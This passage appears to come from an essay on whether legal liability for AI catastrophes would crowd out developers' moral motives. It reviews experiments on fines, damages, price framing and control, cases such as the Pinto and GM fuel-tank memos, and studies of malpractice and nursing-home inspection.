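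Players could also see which members of their group had paid damages, but only under a liability rule. After each round they could give one another disapproval points, which in the last ten of the twenty rounds cost both the giver and the receiver a little money. Some of the apparent rise in moral concern may therefore have been a wish to avoid public disapproval. Liability would probably add less of this pressure for a frontier developer, since the public would likely learn who had caused a catastrophe even if nobody sued.

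The disapproval points also count against the theory. According to the model, paying damages under full strict liability should carry no stigma, because everyone takes the same care. But players disapproved of anyone they thought had caused harm, even if that person had paid for it or the group had come out ahead. People who paid under strict liability received about as much disapproval as people who paid under negligence, although those who paid under negligence had certainly made their group worse off. If the public reacts to AI disasters in the same way, developers will fear for their reputations under either rule, and the supposed advantage of negligence largely disappears.

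Strict liability also discouraged some worthwhile actions. In situation C, causing harm was better for both the player and the group, even after full compensation, yet players declined to do it 17 percent of the time under full strict liability, compared with 6 percent under negligence. A developer with the same reluctance might hold back a medical model that would save far more people than it hurt. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often caution is the right choice, which may be quite often for releases that could end in catastrophe.

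### What a negligence verdict adds

A court that finds a defendant negligent makes it pay, says how it should have behaved, and blames it for falling short. In *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, Eisenberg and Engel (2016) tried to separate these effects from one another and from people's existing reluctance to hurt a bystander. In their experiment, one participant chose how much of a risky activity to carry out, and a second, passive participant could lose money from it.

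When the active participants knew only the possible profits and losses and which level would earn them the most, 86 percent chose that level. The share fell to 65 percent when they also knew which level was best for both people together. In the next stage, those who exceeded this standard and caused harm had a 50 percent chance of an official rebuke, and 58 percent still chose the most profitable level. When damages accompanied the rebuke, 33 percent did. Announcing the standard without a penalty therefore lowered the share by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as the 25-point drop when damages were added.

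Eisenberg and Engel repeated the experiment with a computer as the victim and concluded that an intrinsic reluctance to harm a person had no effect of its own. Taken at face value, that would mean *m* was close to zero and liability had nothing to crowd out.

The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld doubts this conclusion. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he argues that the experimenters presented the choice as a complicated investment problem and at first told participants only how to maximise their own profit. Participants may not have noticed that the choice was a moral one until the standard was stated. If he is right, the standard brought out a motive they already had.

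An AI company's release decision can closely resemble Eisenberg and Engel's first stage, with a revenue forecast and a small probability of harm to strangers. A clear legal standard might remind people at the company that they are also making a moral choice. But ordinary negligence law rarely sets a precise standard in advance. As Geistfeld notes, juries have to decide what counts as reasonable care without a definition, so a developer might face the threat of damages without the clear instruction that had such a large effect in the laboratory.

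### Can a court order buy a clear conscience?

Deffains and Fluet assume that forced compensation relieves guilt as fully as voluntary compensation does. They remark that strict liability in effect makes injurers "purchase a clear conscience", which they would not do by choice. If forced payment does relieve guilt, people should take less care when their money goes to the victim than when the same sum goes elsewhere.

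In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) compared fines with damages in an experiment in Bonn that paired 154 potential injurers with as many potential victims. An accident cost the victim 300 points. The injurer could spend up to 240 points on care, which lowered the chance of an accident from 100 percent to as low as 20 percent. After an accident, some injurers paid nothing, some paid a 270-point fine to a charity, and some paid the victim 270 points in damages.

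Injurers took more care when they faced damages than when they faced a fine. Deffains and Fluet's assumption predicts the opposite, because a fined injurer leaves 300 points of harm uncompensated and one who pays damages leaves only 30. Injurers spent an average of 49 points on care when they would pay nothing, 99 when they faced a fine and 125 when they faced damages. A purely selfish injurer would have spent 45 under either the fine or the damages.

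Payment may still relieve guilt despite this result, because another motive may have outweighed the relief. Injurers may have felt more responsible for a victim they had to compensate, or resented ending up much poorer than that victim. A fine also did some good, because it went to charity. Still, the experiment does not support the worry that people become careless when they know their victims will be paid.

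If being forced to pay did not reduce a developer's guilt, liability would lower the chance of disaster more than the model predicts. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would give harm a weight of *k* + *m*, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 2.4 percent instead of 2.6 percent.

The chance of disaster would be much higher if a partial payment relieved all the guilt. A company that had handed over everything it owned might feel that it had settled its debt, even though its victims had received only a tenth of their losses. If its leaders expected to feel that way, *w* would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 9.1 percent, nearly three times the figure with no liability. Baumann and colleagues could not test this, because their injurers repaid 90 percent of the loss.

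### Harm that nobody can pay for

The model also assumes that injurers are rich enough to pay. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) reports an experiment in which some were not. Each potential injurer had 40 points and could spend 1 point per round to lower the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident wiped out everything the victim had, which was 30 points in some sessions and 50 in others. In the 50-point sessions, the injurer could never repay the whole loss.

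Participants paid for safety 52 percent of the time with no liability, 67 percent under strict liability and 71 percent under negligence. Being unable to pay for the full loss made no significant difference under either rule. This is mildly reassuring, but even the participants who couldn't pay in full could cover at least 70 percent of the larger loss. An AI company might be able to cover only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, or much less.

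In a less encouraging result from the experiment, participants who had already played one phase bought more safety when the victim had more to lose, but only if there was no liability. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability crowded out attention to the victim's loss. The difference was only just statistically significant and appeared only in the second half of the experiment, so this is a hint at most. If developers reacted the same way, they would focus on the most they themselves could lose and think less about how much worse the harm to others could be.

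That would matter most for a judgment-proof company. Take a developer worth $50 billion, with an *m* of 0.3, that is certain to be held liable for whatever it can pay. If it causes a $500 billion disaster, the damages count for $50 billion in its decision, and guilt about the other $450 billion counts for $135 billion. For a $5 trillion disaster, the damages still count for $50 billion, but the guilt counts for nearly $1.5 trillion. As the disaster gets bigger, guilt makes up more of the developer's reason to avoid it, so a smaller drop in *m* would cancel out what liability adds.

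Those figures are based on the assumption that guilt grows in proportion to the harm. People probably do not feel ten times worse about ten times as many victims, so guilt may level off too. Money also cannot compensate people who have died, although courts can order payments to their families. If damages repair less of the harm, they should also relieve less guilt and leave more of the original motive in place.

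In the most extreme case, an AI system kills everyone, leaving no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. The expected share paid is zero, so *w* equals *m*, and liability for that outcome has no direct effect. Liability could still help indirectly, because a developer that secures its systems to avoid lawsuits over smaller accidents may also make the worst outcome less likely. But it would do little to encourage precautions that matter only in the worst case, such as holding back a profitable model that has caused no accidents but might escape human control.

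## When a charge makes a duty look like a price

Liability could also change how people at a company think about taking a risk. Suppose a chief executive has always believed that releasing a dangerous model would be wrong, whatever it earned. If a new law makes her company pay for the harm, she may think legislators agree with her. Or she may conclude that the company can release the model as long as it can afford the damages. This is price framing, which means treating a penalty as the price of permission to do the penalised thing.

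People rarely feel guilty about something they have paid for. A hotel guest who pays for an extra night does not apologise for staying. In Deffains and Fluet's model, an injurer still feels guilty about any harm it does not pay for. Seeing liability as a price could remove that guilt too, even before any harm occurs. The chance of disaster in the invented example would then be 9.1 percent, the same as when a partial payment relieves all the guilt, compared with 3.2 percent with no law.

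Repealing the law might not bring the guilt back. By then the chief executive would be used to thinking of the release as something the company could pay for, and repeal would only remove the charge.

### The Haifa day-care centres

The best-known evidence for price framing comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. If a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract with parents did not mention any consequences for lateness. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Then six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explaining why. The other four never had one.

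The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child and was added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. By comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

Average number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
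| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

At the six centres, which had about 34 children each, the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten. Most parents still came on time on most days. Lateness took three or four weeks to reach its new level.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they cannot use their data to decide between them. In one, parents had thought the teacher was being generous by waiting and that they should not abuse her patience. The fine turned her waiting into a service with a price, and parents bought as much of it as they found convenient. The researchers add another social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after week 17. They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

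The other explanation works even if parents are completely selfish. Before the fine, they did not know what a manager would do if they were late too often. She might have expelled the child. When she charged 10 shekels instead, they concluded that she was lenient and that nothing worse would happen. They still believed this after she dropped the fine.

This second explanation would apply even to an AI company with no conscience. A developer cannot be sure what would happen to it after a catastrophe. The government might shut it down or prosecute its executives. If a legislature set a small fixed payment as the only consequence, the developer would learn that it had less to fear than it thought. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not do this. They leave existing remedies in place, and nobody would think that a fine for failing to file a report was the full punishment for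 a disaster.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If parents had learned that the punishment was mild, managers could have fixed the problem by threatening a harsher one. If parents had stopped feeling guilty, a heavier fine might have got them to come on time, but only while it lasted. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness under either explanation.

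*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres over 18 weeks, recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness rose again in the six centres that introduced a 10-shekel fine, and this time there was a further, statistically significant rise when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

That last result seems to conflict with the idea that incentives do the most damage to people who care the most, since these families had shown the least restraint. But they may have had the longest journeys from work and been trying harder than anyone else to arrive on time. Some of the pattern is also arithmetic, because if every family had doubled its lateness, those who were late the most to begin with would have added the most.

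Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In a 2020 survey experiment, online participants read about the day-care situation and said how they would behave. Some read about one of two fines, and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. A companion survey used the same approach for reporting income on a tax return. In both surveys, participants said they would break the rule less often if there was a fine, and expected the same of others. They returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. Their stated reasons showed very little sign that the fine had weakened social motives.

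The survey participants were responding to an imagined situation, and people may be bad at predicting how a fine would change their feelings. The Haifa study recorded what parents actually did, but it was run by one pair of researchers in one city, and the fine was smaller than the cost of an hour's babysitting. It seems that a small fine can backfire, but that most fines probably do not.

### Pro-social and self-interested people

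An experiment can show no effect on average even when crowding out is strong. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) offered participants a contract to do a task that took real effort. Participants received their pay as soon as they accepted, and anyone who then didn't do the work kept the pay but left a partner with extra work.

The contract came in several versions. One had no clause about paying for a breach. Another required a payment to the partner that was small compared with the extra work, and a third required a payment in proportion to that work. Average performance was the same in all three.

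The researchers then divided participants by their social value orientation, a measure of how much people care about what others get as well as what they get themselves. Pro-social participants kept to the contract much less when it required a payment for breach. Self-interested participants kept to it more, as they would if responding to an ordinary price, and the two effects cancelled out.

In a fourth version, anyone who broke the contract had to pay the experimenter, and the partner got nothing. Participants therefore could not see the payment as buying the right to leave the partner with the work. Pro-social participants now kept to the contract more. Kornhauser and colleagues regard this as causal evidence for price framing, because the charge stopped crowding out the moral motive once participants could no longer see it as an exchange.

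Deffains and Fluet's model can explain only part of this. It predicts the extra care when the money goes to a third party. It also predicts that people will be more careful if they must pay the victim than if they pay nothing, but the pro-social participants became less reliable. Either they came to care less about their partner's extra work, or paying relieved more of their guilt than it should have.

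A founder who sincerely wants to prevent harm is more like the pro-social participants than the average participant. If a handful of such people control a company's releases, as at Anthropic, an average effect of zero across a mixed group is weak evidence of how liability would affect them. A government that tracked the whole industry's safety spending could also miss the effect, because the total might stay flat while the most careful developers spent less and the least careful spent more.

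That might make the public safer, because extra care usually does more good at a company that takes very little. Suppose one developer in the invented example gives harm a total weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Their chances of disaster are 2.0 and 9.1 percent, which average 5.5 percent. If a law brought both weights to 0.3, each would have a 3.2 percent chance. But this assumes the two could do equal damage. If the more careful developer also had the most powerful model, its loss of concern could easily add more expected harm than the other's improvement removed.

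### A broken promise and an accident

This result seems to conflict with the experiment in Quebec and Strasbourg, where liability appeared to make people care more about avoiding harm to others. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the apparent conflict.

Kornhauser and colleagues studied a contract. When a contract sets a payment for not doing the work, a participant can reasonably read it as an agreement to do the work or pay, so a partner who is paid instead still gets something the contract provides for. The players in the liability experiment had no agreement with the people they harmed, and they may have taken a rule that made them repay the loss as a sign that causing it was wrong.

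The experiments also differed in what good behavior required. Participants with a contract had to keep working, and people who want to stop may readily accept an excuse. In the liability experiment, a player only had to choose the less profitable of two actions. The contract payment went to a particular partner, and a participant might feel they owed that partner nothing more, whereas players in the liability experiment harmed several strangers, who could show their disapproval. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

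An AI catastrophe would be much more like the accident, because most of its victims would be strangers who had never agreed to the risk or to a price for it. Developers are therefore less likely to see damages as a price than the contract experiment alone would suggest.

A published safety framework is closer to a contract, because the developer has promised to do certain things and must keep spending time and money on them. The state laws now fine developers that break that promise. For the smallest company the laws mainly target, which has $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The Haifa fine was 0.7 percent of a month's bill. A company could easily see such a fine as a fee for skipping an expensive test. But the fine goes to the state, as the payment in the fourth version went to the experimenter, and that should make it look more like a punishment.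 It would be unwise to rely on that, because the same change of recipient had the opposite effect in the Bonn accident experiment, where people took more care if they would have to pay the victim.

### Business decisions and ethical decisions

If a penalty makes a duty look like a price, people should describe their choice differently when a penalty applies. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, tested this in experiments where people played managers who could cooperate for the common good or look after themselves. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and penalties than under no system at all. The second study suggested that this was because people tended to see the choice as a business decision when there were penalties, rather than as an ethical one.

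This result applies more directly to companies than the Haifa result does, because managers can easily see a choice as a business decision. Liability for AI disasters could count as a weak penalty even if the sums seem enormous, because a developer may expect to win in court or may be able to pay for only a small part of the harm.

Executives at real companies are in a different position from people asked to play managers. By the time a release reaches a chief executive, staff have usually prepared a revenue forecast, a launch date and a comparison with competitors. If everyone already treats the release as a business decision, liability cannot cause that shift and could only add the harm the release might cause to a calculation that had left it out.

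Supporters of crowding theory often cite Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's Swiss survey about a nuclear-waste site alongside the Haifa study. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that among 305 residents, the share willing to accept the site fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent once the question included an offer of money. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The amount offered made no difference.

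Like the day-care fine, the offer may have turned a civic duty into a transaction. It may also have made people think the site was more dangerous than they had assumed. Either way, the survey did not test liability, because the Swiss residents would have received money for bearing a risk, while a liable developer loses money for imposing one on others. A closer parallel would be a developer offering a town cash for permission to run a dangerous experiment nearby. The survey also asked people what they would do, so anyone who dismisses the 2020 replication for that reason should be equally cautious about this result.

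### The Pinto memo

The most famous story of a company pricing its customers' lives is about the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car from the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of knowing from crash tests that rear-end collisions would easily rupture the fuel system, and building the car anyway because the assembly line was already tooled. Writers on business ethics often explain the decision by "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a choice has a moral side. They trace the idea to Tenbrunsel and Messick.

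The evidence for the story was an internal Ford memo, whose figures Mother Jones (1977) printed. Ford estimated that an $11 part would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Fitting the part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. In the popular version, Ford concluded that letting people burn and paying their families would be cheaper.

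Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor and product liability expert, rebutted this version in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to the summary of his findings in WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, the memo concerned American vehicles in general and fires after rollovers. The memo did not estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits, and its value for a life came from federal regulators. Its figures fit this account, since the 12.5 million vehicles include 1.5 million light trucks.

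The economist Kip Viscusi agrees that the memo dealt with rollovers and that Ford wrote it because regulators were considering a new safety standard. But in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), he says that Ford took the $200,000 from what courts typically awarded for a death. If he is right, the memo shows a company using liability as its price for a life, rather than using the government's price to argue with the government, as in Schwartz's account. Either way, the memo doesn't show how Ford's executives thought when they approved the Pinto's fuel tank.

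The size of the price mattered. If Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000 and kept its other figures, the $11 part would have been worth fitting.

### The General Motors fuel-tank case

General Motors is a better example of a company pricing lives. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote a short memo for the company on deaths from fuel fires. Like Ford, he valued each death at $200,000, and he concluded that preventing every such fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car to General Motors. But he also warned that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life". Ivey evidently did the calculation without forgetting that it concerned people's deaths, though the memo may have affected its readers differently.

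Years later, a speeding drunk driver ran into the back of a Chevrolet Malibu from the 1979 model year. The fire left six people badly burned, among them Patricia Anderson and her four children. Their lawyers argued that General Motors could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank further from the bumper, for $8.59 per car. They used Ivey's memo to explain why the company had not. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

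Viscusi thinks the company's real mistake was to put such a low value on preventing a death. Economists usually estimate this value from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 workers accepts an extra $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. This figure is called the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote. Around the time of the Malibu trial, typical estimates were about $7 million. At that value, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car, and moving the tank would have been an easy decision.

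Court awards for a death are much lower because they mainly replace the income the family has lost. A company that values a life at the damages it expects to pay will therefore spend far too little on safety, even if it always pays in full. Treating the duty as a price would be less dangerous if the price were right. A manager who felt no guilt but counted each expected death as $9.1 million would often be more careful than one who felt quite guilty but counted it as $200,000.

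### What mock jurors punished

Viscusi tested whether jurors would forgive a company that did the cost-benefit calculation properly. He asked almost 500 jury-eligible people to consider a car accident in which someone had died because of a vehicle's electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company had rejected it, declining to spend $4 million per life saved. He told them all that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design, then asked whether they would add punitive damages. In a follow-up, he gave 206 other people two more versions of the case.

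| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer made the comparison, but the company did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
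| Made the comparison, and explained that similar ones had led to other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

Respondents imposed the smallest penalties on the company that had not done the calculation and on the one that had done it and gave a good explanation. They imposed the largest on the company that had followed the government's method. Viscusi suggests that they started from the value this company placed on a life and went above it to make the company care more about safety. If so, a company would face a larger penalty for valuing lives more highly.

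Critics have doubted that such experiments justify reform. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result was unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that related research by Viscusi and Reid Hastie had not made the case for changing the role of juries. Participants in these experiments also read a short scenario and name a figure, without spending weeks listening to both sides or arguing with eleven other jurors. Courts can also correct a jury's award. The original Pinto jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, which was later reduced to $3.5 million.

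Mock jurors may also have had a moral point. Many people think it is worse to cause a death after deciding that prevention is too expensive than to cause one through oversight. If society wants companies to treat some risks as wrong, jurors who get angry when a company puts a price on a life are sending that message. Their anger could help prevent price framing, although it would also hurt companies that were trying to be careful.

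### Weighing costs under the negligence rule

Courts normally expect this kind of weighing in negligence law. Under a well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. It would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so under Hand's formula a developer may reasonably do without it. A developer can know this only if someone estimates the probabilities and the damage and compares the expected harm prevented with the cost.

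If the disaster happens, a jury considers the 0.8 or 1.0 percent risk knowing that the harm has occurred and that the developer decided in writing that $5 million was too much to spend. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in an escalator injury case that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability". The people protected by the company's other choices do not appear in court. In a case against Chrysler, for example, the jury had to compare the cost of a better door latch, 50 cents per vehicle, with the death of a six-year-old boy. It awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

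To find out what reasonable care requires, a developer has to compare the cost of safety with the value of lives, but a jury may treat the comparison as proof that the developer did not care. This problem may be especially serious for catastrophic AI risks. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that mock jurors made their largest errors in applying negligence rules when a loss was unlikely but large. A sample of state judges made fewer mistakes.

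The bind could affect a sincere developer in two opposite ways. Its leaders might respond to the threat of an angry jury by refusing to trade lives against money, which would preserve their view of safety as a moral duty. Or they might just stop making the comparison, as Viscusi suspects carmakers did. A 315-page report that General Motors commissioned on its faulty ignition switches, which the company linked to 13 deaths, mentions no safety study of the switch. It describes the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed that something should be done and knew that nobody would do it. Viscusi concedes that nobody has established whether fear of lawsuits produced this culture. But the example suggests that a company can stop putting a price on lives without becoming more concerned about them.

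He proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse safety features using the government's methods and its value for a life. If the analysis found that a feature was not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the victims' lawyers could not introduce it. If it found the feature worthwhile and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would have no protection. This would remove the penalty for careful weighing and correct the value companies put on a life. Someone worried about price framing could object that it would also teach every engineer to think of a death as a $9.1 million cost. That would probably be an improvement at a company that had been using court awards to value a life, but perhaps not at one that had refused on principle to take the risk.

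A safe harbour would be harder to design for frontier AI than for cars, because carmakers can use decades of crash records to estimate how many deaths a part will prevent, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Even so, the dollar value a developer assigns to the deaths can matter more than a fairly large error in their probability. Suppose a release would earn $200 million and carries a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $9.1 million per life, the expected loss is $910 million, and the developer should hold the model back. If the developer is worth $50 billion and counts only what it could lose in court, the expected loss is at most $5 million, and release looks highly profitable. A company that had calculated both figures would also have a strong reason not to keep a record of them that a jury might see.

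## Control, distrust and professional pride

A penalty can also weaken the safety motive of someone who would never think of it as a price for taking risks. An engineer might spend her evenings trying to get a new model to help with a biological weapon, because she wants to find the danger before anyone else does. After a liability law passes, the company's lawyers send her a list of required tests and ask her to sign for each one. She may conclude that they don't trust her judgement, run only those tests and stop working in the evenings.

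The developer still thinks it would be wrong to help cause a disaster. But she used to work carefully by choice and was proud of it, and now she does it because someone is checking.

### Pressure and information

Deci and the psychologist Richard Ryan built cognitive evaluation theory on Deci's idea that people like to feel competent and in charge of what they do. According to the theory, a reward, penalty or inspection can change both feelings, because it pressures people to behave in a certain way and tells them how well they are doing. People who mainly notice the pressure feel less free and lose interest in the task, while those who mainly notice the information gain interest if they learn they are doing well and may lose it if they learn they are doing badly.

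Psychologists who use the theory usually count threats of punishment as pressure, but a court judgment can also be informative. If a judge explains which tests a careful company would have run, engineers elsewhere can learn from the explanation, and those who already run the tests can take some pride in that. The theory therefore allows liability to strengthen or weaken people's motivation, depending on whether they mainly notice the information or the pressure. That makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure what people noticed as well as how they behaved.

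The theory was also developed with enjoyable activities in mind. An engineer may find safety tests tedious but run them because she does not want anyone to die. Pressure could make the work even less pleasant without changing how much she cares about preventing deaths, so experiments with puzzles are weak evidence about how pressure affects an intrinsic motive for safety.

### The hidden costs of control

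In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people do less for someone who shows distrust in them. Students in Zurich played in pairs. One student, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, started with none. Every point the agent gave up earned the principal two. Before the agent chose how many to give, the principal could leave the choice open or insist on a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. Agents stated in advance what they would give in either case.

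Insisting on the minimum never raised the average amount agents gave. A principal who expected agents to be purely selfish would always have insisted on it, because such agents would give nothing if free to choose.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free to choose | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 27 | 25 |

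(Figures rounded.)

Most of the agents who reacted badly said that the minimum showed distrust and limited their freedom. Distrust seems to have mattered more, because agents gave much more when the experimenters imposed the 10-point minimum than when the principal chose to.

The smallest minimum reduced giving the most, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's formula predicts if the mere presence of a control reduces motivation. Giving fell by half under the 5-point minimum. If *m* also fell by half, from 0.3 to 0.15, the developer in the invented example that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would leave a 4.1 percent chance of disaster, compared with 3.2 percent with no law.

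Later experiments suggest that the usual effect is smaller. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the sessions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students. Agents again resented control, but usually not enough to make control significantly counterproductive. Control did more harm than good when the researchers paid everyone a flat fee, so that points were worth no money. People may resent control more when acting on that resentment costs them no money.

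Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that a minimum did less harm if it was not aimed at one agent or if it protected something that already belonged to the principal. General liability law has both features, since it applies to everyone and protects people from losing what is already theirs. Few drivers feel insulted that the law makes them pay for the cars they hit. A statute that singled out a handful of AI companies might seem more like an accusation, particularly if its sponsors described those companies as reckless.

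### When patients can sue their doctors

Medicine is a harder test, because most doctors care about their patients and have worked for years under the threat of malpractice suits. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) argue that this threat may crowd out doctors' own reasons for doing good work. Doctors want to help their patients and colleagues, enjoy mastering their field and value their autonomy. But Sage and Underhill base the argument on general research on incentives, and cite no measurement of how liability changes doctors' motives.

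People who argue about malpractice often conflate three claims: that liability improves care, that it makes doctors order tests to protect themselves, and that it makes doctors care less about patients. Most of the data concern the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared quality of care with some measure of liability risk, such as insurance premiums, the number of claims or changes in state law.

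| What the studies measured | Studies | Found no association with liability | Found some association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

(Some studies appear in more than one row.)

Where the reviewers found an association, the evidence was mostly limited. They concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

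Liability could still have improved care without these studies detecting it. In 21 of them, the researchers measured liability by the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance. Negligent doctors attract more claims, as Sage and Underhill point out, so bad care can itself raise these measures, which could hide a real benefit from liability. Doctors also tend not to know their own state's law, and they get their ideas about lawsuits from rumour and anecdote. Many negligently injured patients never sue, and some patients sue without good cause. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are random has little reason to take more care to avoid them.

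Frontier developers employ lawyers who know the law, and a catastrophe is harder to overlook than a surgical error. Liability could therefore deter developers more than it deters doctors, although a developer might still doubt that a court would trace the harm to its model.

### Patients who cannot sue

Researchers have rarely been able to study patients who have no right to sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such a group in the US Military Health System. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can sue over treatment in the same hospitals. All patients can sue over treatment at civilian hospitals.

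*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how the comparison worked. Using records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, the researchers compared the hospital care that active-duty patients received on and off base. To account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they adjusted for the gap in care between the two settings among patients who could sue in either. They also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go where they could sue.

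Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care. They also had 22 percent fewer diagnostic tests. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, though they did not consider this conclusive. Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried.

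This is good evidence that doctors order extra tests defensively. They did so even though they would not have had to pay damages themselves, since suits over treatment on a base are against the government. Researchers at an AI company could likewise become more cautious because of a possible lawsuit, even if they would not have to pay anything personally.

The study is much weaker evidence about doctors' concern for patients. A doctor who orders a scan in case of a lawsuit may care about the patient as much as ever. Frakes and Gruber also compared patients who could sue with patients who could not, and many patients in the two groups had the same doctors. If years of lawsuits had made a military doctor cynical, she would probably be cynical about soldiers and their children alike, so the comparison would hardly show it.

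The review has a similar limit, since none of its outcomes measures how much doctors care. If liability had reduced their concern enough to make care worse overall, more of the studies should have found worse results where liability was higher. That makes large net crowding out unlikely among American doctors. But a smaller loss of concern could have cancelled out some benefit from deterrence, which would roughly explain why most of the studies found no association.

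Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied states that changed how their courts define negligence. Hospital care seemed to improve when the law began to require higher clinical standards, but it did not seem to get worse when states relaxed the standard or capped damages. Cognitive evaluation theory could explain this, because doctors can learn something about good care from a higher standard but not from a cap on damages. Doctors who had learned better practice might also keep to it when the law no longer required it. But ordinary deterrence could explain the improvement too, and the study did not measure motives.

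### Inspecting Australian nursing homes

The studies of doctors don't cover the experience of dealing with the authorities. The criminologists John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied this in 410 Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1990. They interviewed the head of each home and compared the answers with inspectors' records of whether the home met care standards. The homes were small enough that one person's attitude could matter a lot, which makes them a little like an AI company where two people approve most releases.

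The measurements were unusually good. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) report in *Regulating Aged Care* that different inspectors' ratings of the same home correlated at 0.93 or higher, and that 96 percent of the chief executives they approached agreed to an interview. But the researchers could not randomly assign homes to strict or gentle inspectors, so the results are correlations.

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found that fear of punishment explained very little about how well nursing homes complied with regulations. They found some sign that homes complied better if their managers thought inspectors would detect a violation, but whether managers expected punishment to follow, or to be severe, made no difference. However, the sanctions available covered a narrow range, and none was close to a judgment that could cost a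 company $100 billion.

*The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) used repeated inspections to test how managers' attitudes predicted later compliance. The threat of sanctions improved compliance among managers who scored low on emotionality, roughly how strongly they react emotionally, and reduced it among those who scored high. Guilt also predicted better compliance. If the same held at an AI company, a liability law could make a calm chief executive more careful and an emotional one less careful.

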